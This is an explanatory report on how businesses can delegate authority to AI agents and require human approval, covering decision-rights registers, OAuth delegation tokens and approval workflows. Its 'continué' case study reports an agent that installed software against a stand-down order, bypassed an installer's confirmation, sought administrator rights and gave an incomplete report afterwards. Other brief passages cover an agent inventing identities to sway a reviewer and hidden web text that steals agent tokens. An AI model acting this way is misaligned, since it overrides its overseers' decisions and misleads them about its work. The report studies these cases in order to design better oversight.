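Raising the approver's chance of being informed from 10% to 50% increases the benefit from about 0.87*B* to 0.93*B* when α is 0.95. When α is 0.5, the benefit rises from about 0.51*B* to 0.73*B*, nearly four times the gain. Checking is therefore most valuable where the agent's goal leaves something out, as when an agent tasked with keeping a database running has to decide what to do with old records.

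The model assumes that following an informed subordinate is always better than refusing. That assumption is reasonable for many refunds but not for an irreversible deletion, which can be much worse than doing nothing. If the approver refuses whenever she is uninformed, the agent decides no cases, but 90% of requests fail. The shop could accept that for deletions but not for refunds.

The approver may also be less independent than assumed, because all her facts may come from the agent's own request. People also approve requests they have barely read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites Aghion and Tirole in warning that formal human authorisation may not guarantee a human decision. The approver needs a source of facts that the agent does not control. For the archive, this could be a direct view of the disk and the retention policy itself.

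Aghion and Tirole also find that close supervision gives a subordinate less reason to investigate, because he expects the boss to overrule him. This may apply to employees who prepare requests, though there is no obvious reason software would respond the same way.

### From a role to one person

A rule such as "The finance director approves exceptions to the retention policy" names a role, but a request has to reach a person. The shop can find that person with two lookups. A register of decision rights lists the role that decides on each kind of action for each system, and the rota shows who is on duty in that role at a given time. If the rota lists two people or nobody, the shop needs to know before an emergency. It can run the lookup for every hour of the coming week and correct any hour that doesn't return exactly one name.

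Shift changes need a rule too. If the agent sends a request at 05:58 and the shift ends at 06:00, the outgoing manager is the named approver. She keeps the request until she decides or her successor confirms that he has taken it over.

A deputy must be appointed in advance, either by the approver, if the company's rules let her delegate her right to decide, or else by whoever gave her that right. The appointment should state which decisions the deputy may make, when the appointment ends, and when the deputy may act, such as when the approver is on holiday or hasn't replied for ten minutes. It should also cover cases where the approver has a personal interest in the result. The deputy's powers can be narrower than the approver's. For example, a deputy might be able to stop orders for a night but not for a week.

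A refusal by the approver should bind the deputy, because otherwise an agent could take the refused request to the deputy. Deputising can also defeat a requirement for two approvals. A compliance officer who is also the finance director's deputy could give both approvals for the archive whenever the finance director is away. The register should reject that combination and require a different deputy.

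### When practice differs from the chart

An accurate register can still differ from how people actually decide. Shariff, an independent researcher, proposes that an organisation check each decision right in five places: people's roles and influence, the meaning of business terms, written procedures, software permissions, and events in the real world. These can become inconsistent because different teams maintain them.

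In the discount example, the company has just promoted a new regional director, but sales staff still take difficult cases to her predecessor. The sales software may still list him as the approver and block her. Urgent approvals happen by phone, and staff enter them in the system afterwards. Sales calculates discounts from the list price and finance from the net invoice price, so the two may disagree about who has to approve a discount. A reduction of $9.50 is 9.5% of a $100 list price but about 10.6% of a $90 net price. The country manager can approve it under the first calculation, but the regional director has to approve it under the second.

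Shariff proposes a score, the DNA-Coefficient, to measure the gap between the official arrangement and actual practice. An organisation would compare a year of recorded approvals with e-mails and notes that show who really decided. It would also map who meets and writes to whom, and ask staff whom they would consult about a borderline case. Business, technical and governance staff would each have to accept the score before anyone used it. Shariff presents the method as a research agenda and has not yet tried it in a company, so nobody knows whether the score is reliable. Even without the score, a firm can usefully compare records with e-mails for a handful of important decisions.

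An agent that can read the company's e-mail may well notice that everyone asks the predecessor, so Shariff goes too far in also claiming that AI agents cannot perceive informal influence at all. The agent might then mistake his influence, which Aghion and Tirole would call real authority, for formal authority and accept his approval. It should send its request to the new director, who can still ask the predecessor for advice. If the company prefers the old arrangement, it should change the register.

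### What the official texts require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Article 26(2) requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employee who can watch the system but has no right to stop it would not meet that requirement. The Act lets the organisation choose which employee or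 department oversees the system.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The shop's overnight agent would probably not count as high-risk under either heading.

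Singapore's framework covers ordinary business agents but is guidance rather than law. As an example for organisations to adapt, IMDA suggests that senior leaders set the permitted uses, the limits on data access and the escalation procedures. Product teams build, test and monitor the agent, security teams set its basic safeguards, and users follow the rules and report problems. The framework shows who should design the approval system, but each company must still decide who approves a particular deletion.

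The six cyber agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, are more specific. Their May 2026 guidance says that the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, and that organisations should not delegate this decision to the agent. The agencies call for human approval of actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the shop should not have given its agent credentials that can delete the archive.

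An agent following this guidance may use its own judgement to ask for approval when the rules don't require it, but it may not skip an approval that they do require. The phrase "designers or operators" doesn't specify which of the two prevails. A software vendor's designers can't know the shop's retention policy, so the shop should be able to add to the designers' list of actions that need approval.

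The agencies also suggest that several agents should approve actions of moderate risk, and that a human should also approve them when the stakes are high. A second agent may catch mistakes, though Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee. The second agent has no decision right of its own and only applies a standing delegation from a person, who should be identifiable.

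### Decisions that should stay with people

Some decisions should never pass to an agent, however reliable it becomes at routine work, most clearly those about its own limits. An agent that can raise its spending ceiling, choose its approver or switch off its log can remove every other restriction. Shariff makes the related point that whoever sets an agent's goals and permissions gains power over everything the agent does, so the organisation should record who that is and review how they use that power.

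In a November 2026 report for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests the most advanced AI models, Pistillo and colleagues discuss these decisions at the companies that develop such models. They use "Handoff" for the transfer of AI research and development to agents inside those companies. They find that Handoff is least advanced in decision-making, and that people still make the consequential decisions about whether to go ahead. They expect competition to change this, because once agents do most of the work, every human decision slows the rest.

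The report calls for companies to disclose which decisions they will always reserve for people. Its examples include starting a costly training run, releasing a model inside or outside the company, weakening the oversight of agents, and pausing or continuing development after a risk assessment. Outsiders cannot currently tell which of these decisions companies have committed to reserve. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic is considering a requirement for human approval of certain decisions but has not said which ones.

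Reserving a decision for a person achieves little if that person simply accepts what the agent proposes. The report therefore suggests that companies insert flawed proposals as a test and measure how many the human approvers reject. It also suggests that companies disclose any case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway. The report gives no evidence of how well these measures would work. Its list of reserved decisions is a set of examples for policymakers to develop.

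The main argument against reserving decisions for people is that they are slow and sometimes less accurate than software. That is a good reason to widen a standing delegation for frequent, reversible actions, where a company can measure the error rate and correct mistakes. The argument is much weaker for rare decisions with severe or lasting effects, because the company saves little time by delegating them and may have no error rate on which to base the delegation.

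Automatic controls should be able to pause an agent without approval and leave a person to decide whether it may resume, because stopping an agent is often easier to reverse than letting it continue. The report lists shutting down agents or training runs among the decisions that a company might reserve for people. But in an incident that OpenAI disclosed, a person began to review a warning within three minutes, and the training run still continued for another two and a half hours.

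## How delegated authority is written down

The shop now knows who decides on each kind of exception, but at 02:10 the agent and the systems it uses can apply those decisions only if somebody has written them down in a delegation record. The record can be an ordinary document, but software can more easily enforce the parts that are in a credential, which is signed data that another system can check.

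### A record for the shop's agent

A usable record has ten fields. This one is for the shop's agent, which looks after the servers and issues refunds overnight.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Grantor | Ruth Akers, operations director, who has authority over the servers and over refunds of up to $5,000 a day |
| Agent and version | Night agent 3.2, with the model and instructions that Akers approved on 4 January |
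| Purpose | Keep the shop running and settle refund requests between 22:00 and 06:00 |
| Permitted actions and resources | Restart servers WEB-1 to WEB-4; delete temporary files on those servers; refund an order to the card that paid for it |
| Limits | $100 per refund; $100 per customer per day; $5,000 per day in total |
| Approver for exceptions | Servers and order database: the duty manager on the rota. Refunds above a limit: the finance director. Retention policy: the finance director and the compliance officer together |
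| Deputy | For the duty manager: the assistant manager on the rota, after ten minutes without a reply. For the finance director: the managing director, during leave. For the compliance officer: none |
| Expiry | 06:00 on 31 March |
| Withdrawal | Akers or the duty manager, at any time; the payment system and the servers check for a withdrawal before each action |
| Further delegation | None |

Akers can't delegate authority she doesn't have. She has no right to waive the retention policy, so her record can't authorise the agent to delete the archive. If the shop changes the model, the record should lapse until Akers renews it, because the new model may ask for approval more or less often.

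The record should identify servers and accounts by their system identifiers. Vuppala recommends this in Biometric Update because an identifier stays accurate when a display name changes.

The rows on actions and limits set out the agent's delegation envelope. In *Accountable partial understanding*, a paper on the security of agent systems, Dykstra (2026) agrees with the cyber agencies that people, not the agent, must set these limits. The shop should therefore keep the record where the agent can't edit it. Dykstra also wants the agent's authority to narrow when it has less evidence to act on. For example, if the order database is offline and the agent can't confirm a purchase, the refund limit could fall from $100 to $20.

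### Linking a person, an agent and a grant

A payment system that receives a refund command needs proof of who granted the authority and which agent is using it. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose to supply that proof with three tokens, which are small pieces of signed data. Their proposal extends OpenID Connect, a protocol that many websites use for signing in. In the shop's case, it would work like this:

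1. Akers signs in to an OpenID provider, the service that confirms her identity. The provider issues an ID token with information about her.
2. She registers the agent with the provider. An Agent-ID token gives the agent a unique identifier and can also describe its abilities and limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. The reference can be a hash, a short code that software calculates from a token's contents and that changes if anyone alters them. The delegation token also states what the agent may do, when the grant expires and where to check whether she has withdrawn it.
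4. The agent presents its credentials to the payment system. The payment system verifies the signatures and both identities, then checks the expiry, any withdrawal and the permitted actions before it makes the refund.

The delegation token refers to one particular Agent-ID token, so the check fails if anyone attaches Akers's grant to a different agent. However, a valid signature doesn't prove that the signer had the right to make the grant. If the duty manager signed a token for deleting the archive, every signature would be genuine, but the deletion would still be unauthorised. Someone has to check the signer against the shop's register of decision rights.

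Somebody must also turn the grant into rules that software can apply. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks from limits on resources. Resources are usually easy to list, so ordinary software can reliably enforce a limit such as making a folder read-only. A task such as drafting a financial report is harder to reduce to a fixed set of operations. South and colleagues therefore recommend strict rules for resources, supplemented by instructions in ordinary language.

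In an example from South and colleagues, a user writes that an agent may read and change the folders for one project but not the financial folders. A language model converts the sentence into a formal rule, which the user corrects and approves. South and colleagues leave the reliability of this conversion to future work. A user who skims the rule may miss an error, and then a model has in effect written the agent's limits, contrary to Dykstra's advice. The rule also can't list a folder that somebody creates next month, so the system should refuse access to anything unlisted.

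### What the two OAuth standards express

The delegation token is only a proposal, but companies can already use two published extensions of OAuth 2.0. OAuth is the protocol that lets a user give one online service access to data at another, for example when a calendar reads flight bookings from an airline. An authorization server issues an access token, and the service holding the data checks the token.

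*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how a program trades one token for another that it can use at a particular service. An impersonation token identifies only Akers, so the payment system can't distinguish the agent's refunds from hers. In a delegation token, the `sub` field identifies Akers and the `act` field identifies the agent acting for her. To get a delegation token, the agent presents one token for Akers and another for itself. The shop should choose delegation so that its logs show whether Akers or the agent made each refund.

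Another field, `may_act`, names a party that is eligible to act for someone else. The authorization server can check it before issuing a new token. Token Exchange also has a field for the scope of access, but it holds only a list of words, such as "orders" or "profile", which each service defines for itself.

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, allows much more detail. A request can specify actions, locations, kinds of data, a particular resource and a level of privilege, and each service can add its own fields. One example is a payment of 123.50 euros to a named merchant's account. The authorization server shows the user these details and asks for consent, and then the server and the payment service enforce them together.

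The fields can grant more than their author intended. If one entry lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data "contacts" and "photos", it permits all four combinations. A company that wants its agent to read contacts and change photos, but not to change contacts, needs two entries.

Neither standard determines what Akers may delegate, as Vuppala points out in Biometric Update. Their common fields also don't include a cumulative limit, an approver or a deputy, though a payment service could define its own field for the daily total. Jones and colleagues set no requirements for the trust model, so the shop has to choose which servers to trust and how long their tokens last.

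The draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe who is acting for whom, which the existing specifications lack. A second draft, *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), would let a program look up which details a service accepts. Companies now have to agree on those details separately. Both changes would help systems exchange grants, but the shop would still have to choose its approvers.

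### When one agent delegates to another

The night agent needs no helpers, so its record does not allow it to delegate further. A larger job may need several agents. Suppose Akers gives a purchasing agent $1,000 to equip a trade fair stall. The purchasing agent gives a printing agent $200 for leaflets, and the printing agent gives a courier agent $50 to deliver them.

Each grant may narrow the authority but not widen it, a principle known as attenuation. The printing agent can't give the courier agent $250, let it buy furniture, or make the courier agent's grant last longer than its own. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, adds that an agent may combine authority from different sources, provided it holds everything it passes on. If the printing agent also has a grant to read the shop's address book, and may share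 that access, it can pass the access to the courier agent along with the $50.

Even if every grant is smaller than the one above it, the total can still be too high. The purchasing agent could give $200 each to six helpers, who could then spend $1,200 between them. The payment system should therefore count each purchase against every limit above it in the chain. The amount that the courier agent can spend is

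min(1,000 − *s*<sub>1</sub>, 200 − *s*<sub>2</sub>, 50 − *s*<sub>3</sub>)

where *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub> and *s*<sub>3</sub> are the amounts already spent under the first, second and third grants, including spending by agents further down the chain. If the agents have spent $970 of the $1,000 and $40 of the $200, but the courier agent has spent nothing, the three remainders are $30, $160 and $50. The courier agent can spend only $30.

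A company could avoid these calculations by banning further delegation. Bucci warns that agents may share credentials instead. If the courier agent used the purchasing agent's credential, it could spend the whole $1,000, and its purchases would appear in the log as the purchasing agent's.

Token Exchange can record a chain of delegation by placing one `act` field inside another, with the current actor outermost. A service that follows the standard may read the names of earlier actors, but it must base its access decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. The authorization server therefore has to check the earlier grants before it issues the token.

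It's also hard to check whether a grant has narrowed. Lodderstedt and colleagues say there is no standard way to compare two arbitrary requests to see which covers more. Permission to write may include permission to read in one service but not in another, so the server needs each service's rules to make the comparison.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six formats for recording a chain, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose. Bucci favours two other kinds of credential, ZCAPs and UCANs, which prevent a holder from passing on more authority than it has. These would enforce the reduction from $1,000 to $200 to $50, but wouldn't show whether the shop still wants the leaflets.

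Dykstra wants the record to show, at every step in the chain, what the grant authorised, on what conditions, and who remained accountable. A list of agents isn't enough for a reviewer. People must be able to follow the chain back to a human.

### Expiry and withdrawal

Suppose Akers cancels the stall at 10:05 on Tuesday and withdraws the $1,000 grant. The withdrawal must also end the $200 and $50 grants, because both depend on the $1,000 grant. The authorization server must stop issuing new tokens to all three agents, and the payment system must reject the tokens they already have. If Akers withdraws only the $50 grant, the other two stay in force.

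Token Exchange doesn't automatically apply a withdrawal to later tokens. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a single event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so each organisation has to arrange this itself. If the courier agent received a one-hour token at 10:00, it could still spend $50 until 11:00 unless the payment system checked for withdrawals. A one-minute token, like one in the standard's examples, would have expired before Akers cancelled. But agents with such short-lived tokens must keep requesting new ones from the authorization server, and they have to stop if it fails.

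A payment may already be under way when Akers withdraws the grant. Bucci accepts that no system can fully remove this race between a request and a withdrawal. Bucci and Lu say rules should specify in advance whether actions in progress may finish and how to record the result. The shop might let a card payment finish and then ask for a refund, but stop a deletion if it still can.

An expiry date is there in case nobody remembers to withdraw a grant. Bucci argues that authority should end when the reason for it ends, even if the expiry date is weeks away. Software that renews tokens automatically can hide the fact that a grant is no longer justified, because a new token doesn't mean anyone has reconsidered the task.

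The person behind a grant may also become unable to supervise it. Bucci wants systems to track whether that person is available, impaired, unresponsive or permanently incapacitated, using signs such as presence and usual patterns of activity. The draft leaves open who would have the authority to judge this, and monitoring employees this way could be intrusive. Most companies can start with a simpler signal. When Akers leaves or changes jobs, the personnel system can suspend her grants until her successor renews them.

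### Five ways that delegated authority fails

In the draft, Bucci assumes that the technical systems work as designed and identifies five kinds of failure in which an agent with valid credentials could still act without proper authority.

An agent may have too much authority because one grant is too wide or because several grants together allow too much. For example, if one grant lets an agent change customers' bank details and another lets it send refunds to the bank account on file, the agent can send a refund to any account it chooses.

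There may be no reliable evidence linking an action to its authorisation. Bucci describes a system that signed the permission and the request separately, which let an attacker attach a different request to a valid permission. The designers fixed this by using one signature for both.

Enforcement fails when a system checks authority at the start of a session but not when the agent acts. If the printing agent signed in on Monday and Akers cancelled the stall on Tuesday, the agent might still order leaflets on Wednesday. Bucci calls this ghost execution, because the credentials still work after the task has ended.

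If authentication fails, an impostor may be able to use the agent's authority. For example, hidden text on a web page might trick the agent into revealing its token, which a thief could then use to make payments. Bucci and Lu prefer tokens that work only for a particular holder, so a copied token alone is no use to a thief.

Finally, the agent may misinterpret a valid instruction. The duty manager might ask it to "clear" the outstanding refund requests, meaning to settle them, and the agent might reject them all. If its grant covers both approving and rejecting requests, a check of its credentials would find nothing wrong.

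These failures can occur together. According to Bucci, an AI agent and a person wrote a draft internet standard about this governance gap and submitted it through an open channel without the working group's authorisation. The records listed a valid contributor, and an automatic notification revealed the draft.

The five groups overlap. For example, the leaflet order is also a bounding failure if the grant should have ended when Akers cancelled the stall. The draft doesn't estimate how often each failure happens, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a guide to where an organisation should spend most effort. Checking the shop's record against it draws attention to the purpose, which none of the shop's systems can enforce.

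### Context that the fields cannot hold

The main objection to such records is that authority in a business depends on context that doesn't fit into fields. Suppose the shop's staff may accept late refund claims from "good customers". They know this means people who have ordered for years and rarely complain, and that the owner is less generous when cash is short. A field could require at least ten past orders, but that would exclude a new customer whom the owner had promised a refund by phone.

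Bucci and Lu concede that any technical representation of authority leaves out part of the legal and organisational arrangements behind it, and that unstated expectations often get lost between organisations. The shop could add more fields, but South and colleagues warn that formal policies can become long and complex, and often need changes for each system.

The usual reply is that the record doesn't have to settle every case. South and colleagues suggest sending a request to a person whenever it involves a resource that nobody has explicitly approved or forbidden. At the shop, the late claim would go to a manager who can ask the owner about the promise. This works well when the system can recognise that a case is unclear, because the fields then only have to define the safe cases.

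A written authorisation doesn't stop an action that satisfies every field but is still wrong. Suppose a shop's staff agree in conversation to investigate a customer for fraud, and the next day the agent refunds that customer $90. The refund is within every limit, so the agent has no reason to ask for approval. The shop could require approval for every refund, but South and colleagues share OpenAI's concern that people who receive too many requests will approve them automatically.

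The shop can instead set its limits to allow for what the record leaves out. The $100 limit keeps the loss from one such mistake small, and staff can review a sample of refunds the next day.

Some context can also guide the agent without becoming a strict rule. Bucci and Lu suggest treating some limits as preferences and enforcing only those whose breach would have serious consequences. For example, the agent's instructions could include a preference for long-standing customers when a claim is slightly late, while the payment system enforces the $100 limit.

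## How a request becomes a valid approval

A delegation record names the person who decides on an exception, but it can't show whether she has agreed to a particular one. The shop also needs an approval system, a separate program that stores each request, sends it to the named approver and records her answer. The agent can submit a request, but it can't alter the request afterwards or write the answer.

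### From proposal to execution

At 02:10 the shop's agent submits a request to stop taking new orders. The request is "proposed" while the approval system checks that it is complete and looks up the duty manager on the rota. Once the system has sent it to her phone, it is "pending". The manager may then approve or refuse it, the agent may withdraw it, or it may expire if she doesn't answer by the deadline. Only an approved request can be executed.

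A pending request gives the agent no more authority than it had before it asked. Approval allows the action but doesn't oblige the agent to take it. Suppose the manager approves at 02:20, and at 02:21, before the agent has acted, the hosting company finds a larger disk. The agent should withdraw the request because the reason for it no longer exists. The manager can take back her approval at any time before the agent acts.

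Refusal, expiry, withdrawal and execution all end a request. If the manager taps "approve" at 02:58 on a request that expired at 02:55, the tap has no effect. The order of events is determined by the approval system's clock. After a request expires, the agent may do only what its existing instructions allow. To ask again, it has to submit a new request, which should show that the earlier one was refused or went unanswered.

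The manager may want to approve a request with a change, such as stopping orders only until 04:00. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that a choice between allowing and denying is too crude for agents, and adds six other responses, including narrowing what an agent may do and modifying the details of its command. But if the manager answers "yes, but not for too long", the agent has to decide for itself how long the approval lasts. The approval system should put the new end time into the request and ask the manager to confirm the changed version.

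### The shop agent's request

The manager has just woken up and has a few minutes to decide. Her phone might show this:

| Item | Request |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Turn off new orders on the shop's ordering system, once, until a member of staff turns them on again |
| Affected data | No existing order or customer record changes |
| Reason | The order database has 5 GB of free space and uses 1 GB every ten minutes, so it will be full at 03:00. The hosting company can't enlarge the disk before morning |
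| Alternatives | Delete the old archive. The retention policy forbids this, nobody could restore the archive, and the finance director and the compliance officer would both have to agree |
| Can staff undo it? | Yes, with one command. The shop can't recover the sales it loses in the meantime, about $900 by 06:00 |
| Deadline | 02:55, so that customers who are already paying can finish |
| Effect of refusal | The database fills at about 03:00. New orders then fail, and the shop may charge some customers without recording what they bought |

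The approval system, not the agent, should produce the description of the action, using the command itself. If the agent described deleting the archive as "routine storage clean-up", the manager would be approving something different from the command that runs. The agent has to supply the reason, so the row for the reason should link to the disk monitor, which the manager can open herself.

Without the last row, refusal would look like the cautious choice, although here it would probably cost the shop more than approval. The request also covers only one action. If it were a request to "stop orders or free some space", approval would leave the agent to choose between them.

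### One approval for one action

An approval should be a deliberate answer to a particular request, such as pressing a button on the screen that displays the request. An "OK" in a chat might be a reply to some other message. The system must then make sure that the approval covers only the request the approver answered.

Suppose an agent with a $100 refund limit asks the finance director to approve a $450 refund. If the approval system records only "refund approved", the agent could pay $540 by mistake, send the money to the wrong card, or pay twice. The system should calculate a hash from the amount, the order number and the card, and have the director sign it. Her signature would then not match a refund of $540. The approval should also have a unique number that the payment system accepts only once.

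Online payments in the European Union already work like this. Since September 2019, technical standards under the second Payment Services Directive have required banks to show a customer the amount and the payee when she confirms an online payment, unless an exemption applies. Her confirmation produces a code specific to that amount and payee. The bank may accept the code only once, and any later change to either detail, for example by malicious software, makes the code invalid.

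For a batch of payments, the rule also allows one code to cover the total amount and the listed payees. The shop could likewise let the director approve twelve refunds at once, as long as she can see all twelve and the agent can't add another.

According to PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break*, company finance departments are moving approval outside the agent and tying it to the exact amount, recipient and account. They also want to prevent any single party from requesting, approving and carrying out the same payment. A customer who confirms a payment from her own account doesn't need that separation, but an employee is spending the company's money, so the company also has to check that she has the right to approve the payment.

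Amount and payee are enough to identify most payments, but other actions need more detail. Suppose the finance director and the compliance officer agree to delete an archive that holds records up to 2019, and a colleague then moves the 2020 records into it. The deletion command is unchanged, but it would now destroy more than they agreed to. The hash should therefore cover a list of the archive's contents as well as its name. For an action whose details change constantly, such as buying an airline ticket, the approver can instead agree to a maximum price.

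### Where the check belongs

An agent that checks its own approvals can misread them, forget to look, or follow a malicious instruction to ignore them, so the system that carries out the action should check them instead. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The gym's booking system didn't check whether a caller had the right to cancel other people's places, so the agent cancelled the place of the person ahead of him. He moved from fourth to third, and the agent couldn't undo the cancellation.

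Railway's system had the same weakness when it deleted the PocketOS database. *Payment Execution Finality* (2026), an unfinished draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, applies this point to payments. A program can work out what to pay, and the payment network can confirm who sent the instruction, but neither step authorises anyone to move that sum from that account to that payee.

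Just before the ordering system stops new orders, it should ask the approval system four questions:

1. Is there a genuine answer from the duty manager, or from a deputy who was entitled to act?
2. Did that person have the right to decide when she answered?
3. Does the hash of the approved action match the command that is about to run?
4. Is the approval still unused, unexpired and not withdrawn?

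If every answer is yes, the system marks the approval as used and runs the command. It should do both in a single step so that two copies of the agent can't use the same approval at once. If any answer is no, or the approval system doesn't reply, the command does not run. Tallam applies the same default, allowing an action only when every relevant control has explicitly cleared it.

If an older system can't make these checks, the shop can put a gateway in front of it. This program receives the agent's commands and passes on only the approved ones. The gateway should hold the system's password and the agent should not, because the agent could otherwise bypass the gateway. The check takes very little time. A prototype of the decision-making part of Tallam's design took less than ten microseconds per decision, although Tallam has not yet tested the whole design with working agents.

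### Four things to prove about an answer

The approval system can prove who responded if the manager signs in or uses a signing key that only she holds. An "approve" from her chat account is weaker evidence, since anyone with her password could have sent it.

Proof of the manager's identity doesn't establish that a live person responded. An agent that can control her browser could press the approval button, and the system would record the approval under her account. The shop can reduce this risk by requiring a fingerprint or a PIN on her phone for each approval, provided the agent has no access to the phone.

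The system can also store the exact text on her screen and include it in what she signs. If she later says nobody told her about the lost sales, the shop can check the signed text. This text proves what the system displayed, but not that she read or understood it.

The approval system has to check the shop's register and rota to confirm that she had the right to decide, because neither a fingerprint nor a signature on a delegation token can show that.

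An answer can pass all four tests and still rest on false information. SC Media reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs of agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve it. If an agent claims in its request that a colleague supports the action, the approval system should check that the colleague exists and has expressed that support.

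### The "continué" incident

An agent in a research laboratory at the University of Cincinnati took a word of ordinary conversation as an approval. Cuadros and Maiga (2026) reconstruct the case from system logs in *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*. The laboratory ran six agents. The main one, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled daily work and could run any command on its computer that didn't need administrator rights. Another, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed the main agent's work.

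The head of the laboratory had asked both agents about a new software tool. The main agent recommended installing it immediately, but the reviewing agent objected that nobody had examined its security or shown a need for it. The head decided to wait. The reviewing agent relayed his decision and told the main agent to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged the message. Six hours later, the head forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion. The times below are measured from when he forwarded it.

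| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0–2 minutes | He asks for the day's insights. The agent reports that the laboratory's systems are fragile and presents the tool as the solution |
| 2–3 minutes | He replies "continué", by which he means "go on". The agent announces that it will install the tool "with your approval" and starts in the same turn |
| 3 minutes | The installer asks for confirmation, which the agent can't give, and the installation stops |
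| 4 minutes | The agent runs the command again with an option that skips the question. It installs 107 components and overwrites the register of existing ones |
| 6 minutes | The agent tries to set up a sign-in for the tool, but the computer can't find the necessary program |
| 7 minutes | It installs that program for the whole computer |
| 9 minutes | The sign-in fails again because another program is missing |
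| 10 minutes | It tries to install the missing program with administrator rights, and the computer refuses |
| 12 minutes | He asks what it is installing and tells it to stop. It stops |
| 18 hours | The reviewing agent finds and removes the program installed for the whole computer |
| 3 days | A full review finds the 107 components still on the disk and the register still damaged |

The damaged register no longer listed any of the laboratory's 17 original components, though their files had survived. The reviewing agent's routine check had covered installed programs but not the register or the folders. The main agent's report, 18 hours after the incident, described a failed installation that needed a missing program, but did not mention that nobody had authorised the installation. When the head of the laboratory later questioned the main agent in detail, it generated an account of breaking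 the rules. Cuadros and Maiga treat neither account as reliable evidence of why it acted.

The agent's written instructions conflicted. It was supposed to "ask first" about anything that would leave the machine or that it was uncertain about, but also to "be resourceful before asking" and "try to figure it out." No rule covered software installation, and the system did not rank either instruction above the other. The order to stand down was specific, but it existed only as a message, so no software enforced it.

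The laboratory head was a live person with the right to approve the installation, and he could have reversed his earlier decision, but he had never seen a request. He wrote "continué" before the agent announced that it would install anything, and the agent then ran the first command without leaving time for an answer. Even if he had meant yes, he would have agreed at most to installing the tool. The agent went on to change the whole computer and seek administrator rights without asking again. Cuadros and Maiga recommend a separate authorisation each time an agent moves to a higher level of access. They also say that an installer's confirmation question should require approval from outside the agent, so that the agent can't skip it.

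They also recommend that software enforce earlier refusals. An approval should match one exact command, but a refusal has to block more than that, because the agent could otherwise change a single word and try again. The laboratory's refusal should have blocked every way of installing the tool until he lifted it. The agent could still have sent him new evidence and asked him to reconsider.

Cuadros and Maiga suggest that the forwarded thread made the instruction to be resourceful seem more important than the order to stand down. They call this "ambient persuasion", meaning that ordinary material, not planted by an attacker, precedes an unauthorised action. The case can't show that the thread caused the action, because the agent was already inclined to install the tool and had very broad access, and language models sometimes handle conflicting instructions badly without any such material.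 The agent had run for about two weeks without a comparable incident, which is too short a time to estimate how often this happens.

It is also a single case with one model that is now old, and Cuadros built and ran the system, took part in the incident and then analysed it. The logs are much better evidence for the sequence of events than for any explanation of it. But the argument for formal approvals doesn't depend on the explanation, because a checkpoint that required an approved request would have stopped the second command whether the cause was the thread, the instructions or the model.

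### Singapore's checkpoint for financial agents

On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a design for such a checkpoint, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists the eight companies that helped develop it: Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa. According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR is meant for agents that act on their own, for example by making payments, submitting trades or settling insurance claims.

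Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains how the parts fit together. Before an agent acts, it must supply a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The checkpoint then takes these steps:

1. It compares the agent with a register of known agents.
2. It retrieves the rules that apply to the action, which may come from the law, the company's policies or the customer's own instructions.
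3. A "disposition engine" checks the action against those rules and chooses one of four outcomes.
4. A log that nobody can alter unnoticed records the decision.

The engine can let the action run automatically, let it run but flag it for monitoring ("observe"), hold it for a person to decide ("escalate"), or deny it. If the shop used SAFR, a $40 refund would run automatically and a $450 refund would go to the finance director. "Observe" would suit an unusual but permitted refund, which staff could correct the next day. It would not suit deleting the archive, because the records would be gone before anyone saw the flag.

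Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, lists five factors that affect the outcome: whether the action is reversible, how much money it involves, how badly it could affect customers, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. Some rules, such as spending limits, give a definite answer, while others, such as whether the agent's evidence is good enough, are often matters of probability. Boksic also quotes the paper's criticism that escalation is currently often just "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag". Such a message has no deadline and leaves no audit record, so it lacks most of the states that a request needs.

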